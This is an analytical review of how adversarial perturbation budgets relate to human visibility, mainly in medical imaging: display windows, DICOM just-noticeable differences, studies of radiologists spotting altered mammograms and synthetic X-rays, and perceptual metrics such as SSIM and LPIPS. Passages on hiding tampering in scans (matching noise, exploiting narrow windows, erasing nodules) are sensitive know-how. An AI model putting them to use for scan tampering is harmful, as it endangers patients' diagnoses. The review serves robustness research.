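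On a screen with pixels 0.25 mm wide, viewed from 60 cm, one degree covers about 42 pixels. At that distance, the one-pixel stripes in the table have about 21 cycles per degree, far above the range where the eye is most sensitive, while the eight-pixel stripes have 2.6, within that range. If the viewer enlarges the image fourfold, the fine stripes drop to about 5 cycles per degree and become much easier to see, even though the file and all its norms stay the same.

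The second mechanism is masking, in which a pattern is harder to see when the background already contains strong detail of a similar size and orientation. Noise that is hard to see in fur or gravel stands out against a clear sky. In a chest X-ray, fine noise should be easier to spot in the even black area beside the patient than across ribs and blood vessels. An L∞ budget sets the same maximum change for every pixel, regardless of the background.

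The third mechanism is the eye's response to background luminance, the amount of light coming from the area around the change. Under Weber's law, which holds over much of the normal range, people notice a difference in light when it exceeds a certain fraction of the background. On a typical consumer monitor, light output rises roughly as the grey level to the power of 2.2, so going from level 50 to 55 increases the light by about 23%, while going from 200 to 205 increases it by about 6%. Both are a change of 5 in any norm. The difference in visibility is smaller than these percentages suggest, because the eye is less sensitive in very dark areas and reflected room light washes them out. Diagnostic monitors follow a different curve, designed to make equal steps in grey level about equally visible.

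A viewer's attention matters too. Borji notes that some pixels are more important than others, such as those that form edges or stand out from their surroundings.

### Four studies with human viewers

Four studies from 2018 and 2019 compared norms with human judgement. They asked people to do quite different things.

| Study | Participants | Images | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues | 399 people online | Handwritten digits and small photographs | Name the digit or object |
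| Sen and colleagues | 68 people online, 42 in the analysis | Three photographs | Increase a change until it is just noticeable |
| Fezza and colleagues | 18 people in a calibrated viewing room | 360 attacked versions of 12 photographs | Rate how visible the change is beside the original |
| Salamati and colleagues | 20 students and researchers | Road signs and small photographs | Pick the five images closest to the original |

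Sen and colleagues tested visibility most directly. They started from the assumption that there is a norm under which each image has its own threshold, and viewers notice a change exactly when its norm reaches that threshold. This is weaker than the usual assumption behind norm budgets, that one fixed budget works for all images.

Their test works without knowing which norm is right. If a change moves s values by a grey levels each, its p-norm is

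a · s^(1/p).

Two changes with the same s and the same a have the same norm for every p. If any of these norms matched perception, viewers should notice two changes with the same s at the same strength. Participants pressed a key to increase the change one grey level at a time and stopped when they first saw a difference. On a photograph of a cat, they noticed a change to 288 red values at a median strength of 62 when the values were scattered over the image, and at 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p-value < 0.00001), and it is evidence against using any pixel norm to measure what people see.

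In a photograph of a panda, viewers noticed a change to a central square of 101 by 101 pixels at a median of 6 grey levels, but noticed a change to the entire image only at 9.5. This result is even harder to reconcile with norms, because changing more pixels by the same amount can never reduce a norm. If norms tracked visibility, viewers would have noticed the change to the entire image at the same level or a lower one. Sen and colleagues suspect that the border of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

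In the same study, participants viewing a photograph of a macaw noticed PGD noise at a median L2 norm of about 1,049, and a shift of every value towards mid-grey at a median of about 4,402. Spread over the image's 268,203 colour values, these norms correspond to about 2 and 8.5 grey levels per value. A budget large enough to allow the grey shift at its median norm would therefore also allow PGD noise at about four times the norm at which half the participants could see it.

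Changes were easy to detect because participants knew that the picture would change and could go back to the original at any time. Participants also used their own screens, and the study included only three photographs. These limits affect the exact thresholds more than the main finding, because the same participants judged all the changes. Sen and colleagues found that the 3-norm, which adds up the cubes of the changes, fitted their data better than the other measures they tried, though still loosely.

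Sharif and colleagues used a cruder test, reasoning that two images cannot look alike if one group of people names the object in the original and another group names a different object in the altered version. They compared unaltered images with two kinds of altered ones that used the same or nearly the same budget. The first kind came from attacks designed to fool only the classifier. They made the second kind to mislead people as well, by editing digits by hand or steering the attack towards photographs that looked less like the original. The table shows how often participants chose the right label.

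| Norm | Unaltered | Attack on the classifier only | Attack on people as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, just under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 = 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ = 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

These results show that an image can stay within these budgets and still not look similar to the original, but the budgets are large. An L2 norm of 6 on these small photographs is about 28 grey levels per colour value, and an L∞ norm of 0.1 is about 26. Sharif and colleagues chose the L2 figure themselves after finding no established limit.

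They concede that people might be impossible to fool at lower thresholds, but answer that attackers might then fail too. That answer is weak for medical classifiers, because Ma and colleagues reduced the accuracy of three of them almost to zero with a budget of 1/255. There is no evidence that an attack of that strength could make an observer see a different object. A researcher could reasonably use such a budget as a cautious limit on visibility, though a difference of even one grey level can show as a faint line between two large, smooth areas.

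The ratings that Fezza and colleagues collected correlate strongly with the L2 and L0 norms, although their paper states that norms do not correlate with human judgement. They attacked 12 photographs with six methods at five strengths each, from undetectable to severe, and viewers rated each result beside the original on a five-point scale. The rank correlation with these ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.958 for L2 and 0.915 for L0, but only 0.645 for L∞.

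Of the fifteen specialised image-fidelity measures compared, only one ranked the images better than L2 (0.973). Peak signal-to-noise ratio tied with L2 because it is L2 on a different scale, so the two always rank images of equal size in the same order. SSIM, a widely used measure of structural similarity, scored slightly lower at 0.939.

Sen and colleagues' findings are compatible with this. Fezza and colleagues compared faint noise with severe noise, which nearly any measure of the amount of change will rank correctly. Sen and colleagues held visibility constant and varied the kind of change, and norms are unreliable for that comparison. L2 may therefore be a decent guide to how visible one type of noise is as it gets stronger, but a bad one for comparing noise with a shift, a patch or a change in contrast. The low figure for L∞ is a problem for medical research, which mostly uses that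 norm. But L∞ depends only on the most altered pixel, so the low figure probably reflects attacks that change a few pixels a lot, and it may overstate the problem in studies that use only one type of attack.

Salamati and colleagues found a smaller gap. Their participants looked at up to 20 altered versions of an image and chose the five closest to the original. On average, a participant's choices differed from the group's by 0.73 images out of five, while the five closest images by L1 (the sum of all the pixel changes) differed from the group's by 1.18. People's choices were closer to each other's than to the L1 ranking, but almost four of the five L1 images still matched the group's. The paper reports no significance test for the difference.

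The same researchers also built an attack that uses no norm. A program generates altered images and shows a person only those the classifier gets wrong. The person picks the ones most like the original, and the program produces the next batch from them. On a digit classifier trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.1, this attack found adversarial images in 73.3% of cases, compared with 10% for FGSM. The comparison is uneven because only FGSM had to stay within the 0.1 budget. Still, the result shows that robustness within an L∞ budget is little evidence of robustness to images outside it that people consider similar to the original.

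All four studies used everyday photographs, road signs or handwritten digits, and none recruited clinicians. Sen and colleagues designed their experiment partly to fix weaknesses in Sharif and colleagues' experiment, but none of the four studies replicated another. The basic finding that perturbations with equal norms can differ in visibility should carry over to X-rays because it follows from how vision works, but the thresholds will not, since clinicians look at different images on different screens and search for faint abnormalities.

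Researchers still study norms despite the criticism. Recent examples are *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) and *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026). The second cites Sharif and colleagues.

### Changes within the budget that alter the true class

A budget can also be so loose that a perturbation within it changes the image's correct label. The classifier then makes the opposite kind of error by keeping its answer when the answer should change.

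The choice of norm affects how likely this is. In his lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow showed that L0, L1 and L2 can all place a handwritten digit closer to a different digit than to a noisy copy of itself. For instance, some 7s and 9s are very close together in L1. In L∞, such pairs are almost as far apart as possible (0.996 or more out of 1), because at least one pixel is black in one image and white in the other. A budget of 0.3 or 0.4 therefore seems to leave a wide margin between one digit and the next, which looks like a good reason to prefer L∞.

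Tramèr and colleagues showed that the margin disappears when someone looks for images inside it. For each digit, their program searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then altered the original to resemble it as closely as possible within the budget. They counted a success when more than 70% of human labellers agreed on a new label. With an L∞ budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of digits, and people making the changes by hand succeeded on 26%. At 0.4, the figures rose to 37% and 88%. An L0 attack succeeded on 55%, and in one example changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

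These images expose a weakness in certificates of robustness. A certificate is a mathematical proof that the classifier gives the same answer for every image within the budget:

f(x') = y for all x' with ‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier that was proven to keep the same answer under any change within ε = 0.4 for 87% of test digits. On altered images within that budget, it agreed with people only 60% of the time when a program had made the changes and 12% when people had. The proof is valid, but the property it guarantees causes these errors. If a 3 can be changed into a 5 within the budget, a classifier that must still answer "3" will get that image wrong.

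Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) give a simple example of this in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Suppose a program changes every pixel darker than mid-grey to black, and every other pixel to white, before classifying a digit. Most pixels in digit images are already nearly black or nearly white, so small changes to them have no effect and the classifier is very robust in the L∞ norm. But an attacker can make a 1 look like a 4 to a person by adding strokes in a grey just below the cut-off. The program turns those strokes black, like the background, so the classifier still receives the original 1.

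No choice of ε fixes a norm that doesn't match the task. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives an image a different true label. If a developer makes the classifier robust only up to ε*, it may still fail on harmless changes with larger norms, such as a one-pixel shift. If the developer goes beyond ε*, the classifier will ignore some changes that alter the true label. Tramèr and colleagues found that even digit classifiers trained with L∞ budgets below 0.1 were more likely than undefended ones to ignore such changes.

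The evidence comes almost entirely from handwritten digits, which the researchers say can be a poor choice for studying adversarial examples. They used digits because no other image task had classifiers that were robust within a sizeable budget. The budgets were also very large by medical standards, since 0.3 of the brightness range is about 77 grey levels.

But ε* may be much smaller for medical images, because some abnormalities are faint. A lung nodule might cover 20 by 20 pixels and be 8 grey levels brighter than the tissue around it. Erasing it takes an L∞ change of 8 and an L2 change of 8 × √400 = 160. Raising the whole image by 2 grey levels would not affect the diagnosis, but its L2 norm is about three times as large, so an L2 budget that allows this harmless change also allows an attacker to erase the nodule. The L∞ change of 8/255 is no larger than the budgets researchers often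 use on ordinary photographs.

### The case for keeping norms

Norms are still useful. Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* defends them as convenient to implement and to study mathematically, though it acknowledges that some preserve labels better than others.

Norm budgets also make results comparable. When two research groups use the same images, the same brightness scale and an L∞ budget of 1/255, they allow the same set of alterations. If the rule were instead that an altered image must look unchanged to a panel of readers, the second group would need similar readers, screens and instructions, and could still allow a different set.

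A certificate is a proof that covers every image in a set, so someone has to define the set exactly. Nobody can do this for the set of all images that a radiologist would read the same way. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance measure aligned with human labels if, for any image x, every image with the same label is closer to x than any image with a different label. They prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification problem, because anyone who had one could classify a new image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled example, provided that there was an example of each class. This doesn't rule out measures that are better than norms, but developers can't expect a perfect one before they have a perfect classifier.

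The best reason to keep norms is that a failure within a tiny budget is a real failure. If a chest X-ray classifier detects a collapsed lung but misses it after each pixel changes by one grey level, the classifier is wrong, because the image still shows a collapsed lung. We can conclude this without knowing exactly when a change becomes visible, since this one is too small to affect the diagnosis. Even Jacobsen and colleagues, who set out to show that optimising for norms is harmful, call robustness within a norm "a useful benchmark task".

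A classifier that withstands every attack within 1/255 may still fail when a patient stands slightly to one side, a technician adjusts the contrast, or an attacker makes a natural-looking change with a large norm. Borji argues for testing across the whole range of strengths, including visible ones, and plotting accuracy against strength, as vision scientists do for human observers. Such a curve removes the need to choose one ε as the limit of what people can see. If its horizontal axis is a norm, each type of change still needs its own curve, because changes with the same norm can add faint noise to one image and remove a nodule from another.

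## Visibility on a diagnostic display

A norm budget limits changes to the pixel values in an image file. Radiologists see the image only after viewing software has selected a range of those values to display, resized the image and sent it to a monitor. Each of these steps can make a change much easier or harder to see.

### Bit depth and windows

A CT scanner measures how strongly each point in the body absorbs X-rays and records the result in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. Scanners commonly store 4,096 values, from −1,024 to 3,071, which takes 12 bits per pixel. An ordinary 8-bit picture has only 256 grey levels, so the radiologist chooses a window, the range of values that the software spreads over those greys. Everything below the window appears black and everything above it white.

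An attacker who alters the full-range scan with an L∞ budget of 1/255 can change each pixel by up to 4,096 / 255 ≈ 16 HU. In a window W HU wide, a 16 HU change appears on screen as a change of 16 × 256 / W grey levels.

| Window | Width | One grey level | A 16 HU change on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 80 HU | 0.31 HU | about 51 levels |
| Soft tissue | 400 HU | 1.6 HU | about 10 levels |
| Lung | 1,500 HU | 5.9 HU | under 3 levels |

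In the brain window, the change covers a fifth of the greyscale. Grey and white matter usually differ by around 10 HU or less, so noise of this strength would obscure the contrast the radiologist needs. The same noise might go unnoticed in a lung window, but radiologists usually also view a chest CT in a soft-tissue window, where the noise appears almost four times as strong.

Windows can also hide very large changes. Skull is far above 80 HU, so it stays white in the brain window even if an attacker changes its values by hundreds of units. The change would still be in the input to a classifier that uses the full range, but the radiologist would see it only in a bone window.

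The calculation is different if the hospital's software applies the window first and gives the model an 8-bit copy. A budget of 1/255 then allows a change of one displayed grey level, which is 0.31 HU in the brain window and 5.9 HU in the lung window. If the attacker alters only this copy, a radiologist who opens the original from the archive will see no change. Writing the alteration back into the archive may not preserve it, because CT files normally store whole numbers and rounding would remove a change of 0.31 HU.

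*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) describes attacks on a network that finds faint objects in CT scans of a phantom, a stand-in for a patient. Fast gradient noise caused misclassification rates of up to 75% at intermediate strengths, "while remaining visually imperceptible". For CT, that description means little unless the display window is given, and people use narrow windows to find faint objects.

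### Just-noticeable differences

After windowing, the monitor turns grey levels into light. Diagnostic monitors do this using a curve from DICOM, the international standard for storing and displaying medical images. This curve, the *Grayscale Standard Display Function* (2026), is based on the just-noticeable difference (JND), the smallest difference in luminance that the average observer can perceive for a given target under given viewing conditions.

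The target is a square two degrees wide, filled with smoothly varying stripes at 4 cycles per degree. The background is uniform and has the same average luminance as the stripes. The curve follows from DICOM's procedure, which takes one JND at a time:

1. Start at a low luminance and use a model of human vision to calculate the faintest stripes that the average observer could see there.
2. Add the difference between the lightest and darkest parts of those stripes. The result is the next luminance on the curve.
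3. Repeat the calculation from the new luminance.

Luminances from 0.1 to 10 candelas per square metre span around 200 just-noticeable differences (JNDs), and those from 10 to 1,000 span around 600. A calibrated monitor spreads the JNDs in its own range evenly over the grey levels. For a monitor that runs from 1 to 400 candelas per square metre, the DICOM standard's formula gives about 600 JNDs. An 8-bit image has 255 steps between black and white, so each step covers about 2.4 JNDs. A 10-bit image has 1,023 steps of about 0.6 JNDs each.

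A change of one grey level in an 8-bit image may therefore be visible. If an attacker added stripes like the target's to an even background, with the light and dark stripes one grey level apart, the average observer should be able to see them. On the same monitor, a uniform shift of 16 HU comes to about 120 JNDs in the brain window and about 6 in the lung window.

Calibration makes a step in a dark area about as visible as the same step in a bright area, but fine detail is still harder to see than coarse detail, and a change in textured tissue is still harder to see than one on a plain background. The JND count is exact only for the standard target, and a note in the DICOM text refers to the target's "academic nature". DICOM specifies that the display function acts after the other greyscale adjustments, so it cannot compensate for a narrow window. Room light reflected from the screen removes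 some JNDs, mostly at the dark end. One candela per square metre of reflected light would remove about 30 of the 600 JNDs on the monitor in this example.

Zoom and viewing distance change the spatial frequency that a viewer sees. According to DICOM, the target is about 8.7 mm wide and has 0.92 line pairs per millimetre when viewed from 250 mm away. At 600 mm, it would have to be about 21 mm wide to look the same.

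This matters for attacks on classifiers that work with small images. Many chest X-ray networks receive a 224-by-224 version of an original that is at least 2,000 pixels wide. If the attacker calculates noise for the small version and enlarges it to fit the archived X-ray, each noise pixel becomes a block about ten pixels wide. On a monitor that shows the X-ray 32 cm wide, each block is 1.4 mm wide. Seen from 60 cm, alternating light and dark blocks form a pattern of about 3.7 cycles per degree, which is very close to the DICOM target and within the range where the eye is most sensitive. The same noise would look like fine grain in a thumbnail printed in a research paper.

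Noise at the original resolution has the opposite problem. A mammogram with 4,096 rows has to be shrunk to fit most monitors, which usually averages neighbouring pixels and cancels out much of the noise until the radiologist zooms in.

### Speckle and smooth backgrounds

Ultrasound images contain a grainy pattern, called speckle, that can hide small changes in brightness. It appears even in uniform tissue, because echoes from structures too small for the scanner to resolve reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others. In the textbook case, speckle has a standard deviation of about 5.6 decibels, or about 24 grey levels if the scanner displays a 60-decibel range in 256 levels. Real scanners smooth the speckle, so it varies less in practice, but a change of one or two levels is still small by comparison. A smooth region of an X-ray may have little grain to hide the same change.

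Speckle masks noise unevenly. A grain of speckle is often several pixels wide, so noise that varies from pixel to pixel is finer than the speckle and only partly hidden by it. Simple cysts contain fluid that returns almost no echoes, so they look nearly black and have hardly any speckle. Noise inside one could be visible and could affect the diagnosis, because echoes inside a cyst may suggest that it is not a simple one.

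An attacker also has to preserve the image's natural grain. *CT-GAN* (2019) added and removed lung nodules in CT scans with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained to fool a second network. Rescaling blurred the altered region, and a radiologist might have noticed a patch without noise, so the attack measured the noise in the original region and added random noise of the same strength.

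Few studies directly compare how visible perturbations are in different types of medical image. *Securing the Diagnosis of Medical Imaging* (2024) reports that perturbations with ε = 0.02 were slight but apparent in radiology images, and nearly undetectable in eye and pathology images. The pathology result is what we would expect from masking, because the slides are crowded with detail. But the perturbations appear to have been judged by eye, and the images also differ in colour and resolution.

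Speckle seems to conceal less when the whole image is generated. In a study for the journal *Clinical Radiology*, Cronshaw and Williams asked 182 radiologists to judge 10 real and 20 generated images. They were right about 88% of the time on ultrasound and 91% on X-rays, but only 77% on MRI and 70% on CT, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*. A small change can be hidden in real speckle, but a generator has to reproduce the speckle along with the anatomy. I wouldn't put much weight on the ranking, because each figure depends on a handful of images. AuntMinnie also calls the differences not statistically significant but gives a p-value of 0.015, which would normally count as significant.

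Synthetic ultrasound is harder to spot without the surrounding anatomy. *Enhancing Tip Detection by Pre-Training with Synthetic Data for Ultrasound-Guided Intervention* reports relatively high fooling rates when two senior physicians judged generated images of needle tips from small patches alone.

### How often readers catch altered mammograms

Zhou and colleagues used a GAN to insert cancerous-looking tissue into normal mammograms and remove it from mammograms of patients with cancer. Five breast-imaging specialists then looked at 436 mammograms one at a time, half of them altered. For each, they answered real, not real or unsure. They then studied 100 examples showing an original beside its altered version and an image of the difference, before judging 440 new images.

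| Reader and experience | Altered images caught before training | Real images accepted before | Altered images caught after training | Real images accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14 years) | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 2 (13 years) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12 years) | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 4 (7 years) | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1 year) | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

The study's headline range of 29% to 71% covers only the altered images. Overall accuracy before training, with the real images included, ranged from 53% to 82%.

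Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training helped the more experienced readers recognise fakes but made them somewhat worse at recognising real images. Only Reader 3 clearly improved. Reader 2 caught more altered images but accepted fewer real ones, by a similar margin, as one would expect from someone who had simply become more suspicious. Reader 4 hardly changed, Reader 1 accepted fewer real images without catching more fakes, and Reader 5 caught far fewer fakes than before.

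False alarms would be a serious problem in a hospital, where nearly every scan is genuine. In an earlier session all 100 images were real, although the readers did not know this, and three of the five accepted only 53% to 60% of them. Reader 4 did much better on the mixed set, catching 71% of altered images and rejecting about 6% of real ones, but even that would not be good enough for routine screening. If one scan in 1,000 were altered, a reader with those rates would raise roughly 84 false alarms for every altered scan caught.

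The readers saw the mammograms at reduced size. Zhou and colleagues kept the original 16-bit depth but reduced the images to between 18% and 29% of their original pixels, mainly to make the GAN faster and more stable. Two readers also judged a smaller version, and the researchers conclude that the larger fakes were harder to recognise, but the results for altered images are mixed. Before training, Reader 1 caught 61% of the smaller fakes and 29% of the larger ones, while Reader 2 caught 31% of the smaller fakes and 51% of the larger ones.

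In *Overcoming barriers to data sharing with medical image generation*, radiologists did no better than chance at detecting synthetic images of 128 by 128 pixels, but were 71% accurate on chest X-rays of 512 by 512, where artefacts began to appear. Resolution affects both how many mistakes a generator makes and how well readers can see them, so neither experiment isolates the effect of the display.

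### Suspecting a single image

The readers in Zhou and colleagues' study knew they had to judge whether images were real, which radiologists are not asked to do in routine work. In the blind trial of *CT-GAN*, three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience diagnosed 80 complete lung scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them. One noticed some noise in the images, and the other two reported nothing abnormal about them.

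The 2026 *Radiology* study of synthetic X-rays, by Tordjman and colleagues, also began without telling the radiologists that some images were fake. In this phase, 17 radiologists looked at 154 X-rays, half of them made with GPT-4o, according to the medical outlet ReachMD. After they rated the images' technical quality, the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Only seven mentioned AI-generated images, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (2026). A radiologist would have much less to notice if only one scan in a day's work had been altered.

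Even after a warning, the same radiologists averaged only 70% on a separate set of chest X-rays. RSNA quotes Tordjman as saying that deepfakes often look "too perfect", with overly smooth bones and lungs that are too symmetrical. These clues may be weaker when an attacker edits a real scan, because much of the patient's irregular anatomy can remain.

A newer experiment supports this. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated diseased chest X-rays from text alone, or from text and a real X-ray of a healthy patient. Four radiologists judged 1,280 synthetic and 320 real images one at a time. They caught 56.1% of the images made from text alone, but only 34.0% of those that started from a real X-ray. They accepted 92.4% of the real images. The researchers had not told the radiologists what proportion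 was synthetic, and the radiologists called only 38% of the images synthetic, although 80% were. Part of the low detection rate may therefore come from a reluctance to call so many images fake. The real X-rays were also JPG exports, which usually leave a reader less room to adjust the window than the original files.

Readers do better in some tests. In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists correctly identified 86% of real and 74% of synthetic chest X-rays, and 96.7% of all the images when they voted as a group. Hospitals would struggle to arrange such a vote for every scan. The individual check was quick, though. Radiologists took about 8 seconds to judge whether a real X-ray was authentic, compared with about 28 seconds to diagnose one.

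### Comparing two images

A radiologist who has the original image can look for differences between the two, which should be much easier than telling whether a single image has been altered. The recent studies that use image pairs do not quite test this.

Wang and colleagues placed each synthetic image that a reader had missed beside a real X-ray with the same disease and asked the reader to pick the synthetic one. They report that this improved detection, but an improvement was almost guaranteed because the detection rate for these images started at zero and guessing between two images is right half the time. The real X-ray also came from a different patient than the healthy X-ray the generator had used, so the pair did not show the same scan before and after an alteration.

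Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, used pairs from the same patient. They recruited 26 medical students and 16 doctors online and showed them a real X-ray beside a version altered to show a different condition. Participants scored 67.4% when they had to pick the real image, and 63.7% in a later task with single images. They answered on a slider whose midpoint earned 50, so the scores are not percentages of correct answers. Participants knew that the two X-rays showed different conditions and had to decide which was authentic. A viewer can notice a difference immediately without knowing which image is the original, so the small gap between the two scores does not mean that the alterations were hard to see.

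These experiments all used generated tissue or whole generated images, so they do not show how much pixel noise a clinician would notice. *Now You See It, Now You Dont* (2021) tested adversarial perturbations on a pathologist, who labelled 20 tumour images and their attacked versions, with a duplicate of each pair to allow for inconsistent labelling. But a pathologist can see noise clearly and still give an image the same label. With one reader and 20 images, the test could also have detected only a large effect.

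*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tested visibility more directly by having 330 people recruited online judge whether bird photographs were perturbed, at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. A radiology version would need clinicians who view scans on calibrated monitors and can change the window and zoom. The test would need to run once with single scans and once with the original alongside, because a perturbation that clinicians miss in a single scan could easily be visible beside the original.

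## Perceptual distance measures as a replacement for norms

Researchers have looked for a measure that predicts what people see more accurately than a pixel norm does. The usual candidates are SSIM and LPIPS, which compare two images. Researchers often report FID alongside them, but FID compares two sets of images, so it doesn't measure how different two individual images look.

### SSIM

The structural similarity index (SSIM) slides a small window over both images and compares the pixels inside it. For windows x and y, *Morphology-Aware Implicit Super-Resolution Network for Pathological Images* (2026) gives the formula as

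SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)].

Here μ is a window's average brightness, σ² is its variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two windows, which is high when they get brighter and darker in the same places. The terms with μ compare brightness, and the terms with σ compare patterns. C₁ and C₂ keep the fraction stable in dark or uniform areas, and their usual values for 8-bit images are about 6.5 and 58.5. Identical windows score 1, and the image's score is the average over all windows.

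The table gives the formula's values, computed with a 7-by-7 window, for four changes of 2 grey levels on a background with an average level of 100. All four have the same L2 and L∞ norms.

| Change | Background | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel raised by 2 | Even | 0.9998 |
| Stripes eight pixels wide, +2 and −2 | Even | 0.96 |
| Stripes one pixel wide, +2 and −2 | Even | 0.94 |
| Stripes one pixel wide, +2 and −2 | Textured (standard deviation 20) | 0.995 |

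SSIM accounts for masking, since the fine stripes lower the score much less on a textured background. But it scores the fine stripes as a bigger change than the broad ones, which are easier to see from a normal distance. This is because SSIM's seven-pixel window often fits inside one of the broad, eight-pixel stripes, where the only change it measures is a slight shift in brightness.

SSIM is averaged over the whole image, which is a bigger problem in medicine. If an attacker erases a nodule of 20 by 20 pixels from a 224-by-224 X-ray, only 1.4% of the windows touch the altered area. Even if SSIM fell to zero in all of them, the image would score about 0.986. *Fundus Image Quality Assessment and Enhancement* (2025), a review of work on retinal photographs, warns that SSIM may not be sensitive enough to medically crucial local changes. It also notes that SSIM is sensitive to displacement, so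 a small sideways shift can lower the score even if nobody would notice it.

### LPIPS

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a neural network, usually one trained on photographs, and compares the outputs of its intermediate layers. Each layer produces a grid of locations, with a list of numbers at each location that measures how strongly certain patterns appear there. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, calculate the distance as follows:

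1. Scale the list at each location so that its length is 1.
2. Divide each layer's numbers by the square root of its number of locations, so that large layers don't dominate.
3. Join all the numbers into one long vector φ(x) and take the straight-line distance, d(x, x') = ‖φ(x) − φ(x')‖₂.

The square of d is therefore the sum of the layers' average squared differences. Laidlaw and colleagues mostly use AlexNet, an early classifier for photographs, and compare five of its layers. Those layers never output negative numbers, so each adds at most 2 to d², and d cannot exceed √10 ≈ 3.2.

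The original LPIPS also weights the features using a dataset of human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues leave out this weighting. Distances of 0.5 in two papers may therefore not be comparable. Distances also depend on the network, and AlexNet tends to give values about twice as large as ResNet-50 does.

LPIPS can also rise when an image shifts sideways but is otherwise unchanged. *Morphology-Aware Implicit Super-Resolution Network for Pathological Images* also reports a shift-tolerant version, which is computed over a set of small shifts and takes the lowest distance.

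### FID

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) uses InceptionV3, another network trained on photographs. A program runs every image in both sets through the network, keeps the 2,048 features from its second-to-last layer, and fits a multivariate bell curve to each set. Woodland, Castelo and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, give the squared distance between the two curves, which is the number papers report as FID:

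FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

Each μ lists the average value of each feature. Each Σ is a covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. The symbol tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)².

FID cannot show whether one alteration is visible, because it compares whole sets of images without pairing each altered scan with its original. Suppose a program swapped the X-rays in a set so that every patient got someone else's. Each patient's image would look different and many diagnoses would be wrong, but FID would be zero because the two sets contain the same images. A low FID is at most evidence that the altered scans, as a group, look natural.

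### The neural perceptual threat model

Laidlaw and colleagues start from an ideal. If we had the true perceptual distance between two images, an attacker could use any change that stays below the threshold at which people notice it. Nobody can compute that distance, so they substitute LPIPS. In their neural perceptual threat model, x' is an adversarial example of x if

f(x') ≠ y and d(x, x') ≤ ε.

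"Perceptual Adversarial Robustness" introduces two attacks that search for adversarial images within a fixed LPIPS distance, ε, of the original. Perceptual PGD (PPGD) works like ordinary PGD but measures its steps and its limit in LPIPS. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) maximizes the classifier's loss minus a penalty, λ · max(0, d − ε), where d is the image's LPIPS distance from the original. The penalty is zero unless d exceeds ε. If the resulting image is still outside the limit, the attack multiplies λ by ten and tries again.

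One study checked LPIPS against human vision by showing people recruited online a photograph and its altered version in random order. Each image appeared for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between, and participants answered "same" or "different". The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three strengths each. When the two images were identical, participants answered "different" 4.1% of the time.

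| Attack | Judged different: small budget | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ noise (2, 4 and 8 grey levels) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 noise | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Changes to JPEG compression data | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Slight warping | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

The average LPIPS distance for each attack and strength correlated closely with the share of "different" answers (r = 0.94 with AlexNet). Even a network with random weights correlated better than L2. When people noticed noise, warping and recolouring about equally often, LPIPS also gave them similar distances, whereas pixel norms gave them very different ones. This is decent evidence that LPIPS is better than a norm for comparing different kinds of change.

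The correlation is between averages, though, and averaging removes most of the variation between photographs. The correlation therefore doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts whether a viewer will notice a change to a particular image.

The two perceptual attacks also differ in visibility under the same limit. At ε = 0.5, participants answered "different" for 9% of PPGD pairs and 27% of LPA pairs. Part of the gap may arise because ε is only an upper limit, and PPGD may have stayed further below it. But a tester who sets ε = 0.5 allows both sets of images. Laidlaw and colleagues describe LPA as "remaining imperceptible" while it cuts their most robust classifier's accuracy to 2.4%, but this description understates how often people noticed the changes.

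### Why an earlier study found the opposite

Sen and colleagues had participants increase a change to a photograph until they could just see it, and found that neither SSIM nor a network distance matched human vision. If a measure tracked visibility, all just-noticeable changes to the same photograph should have had about the same value. On the panda photograph, SSIM values differed clearly between FGSM noise and a shift of the whole image towards mid-grey. This is expected, because noise disturbs the pattern inside each window that SSIM compares, while a fairly uniform shift mostly preserves it.

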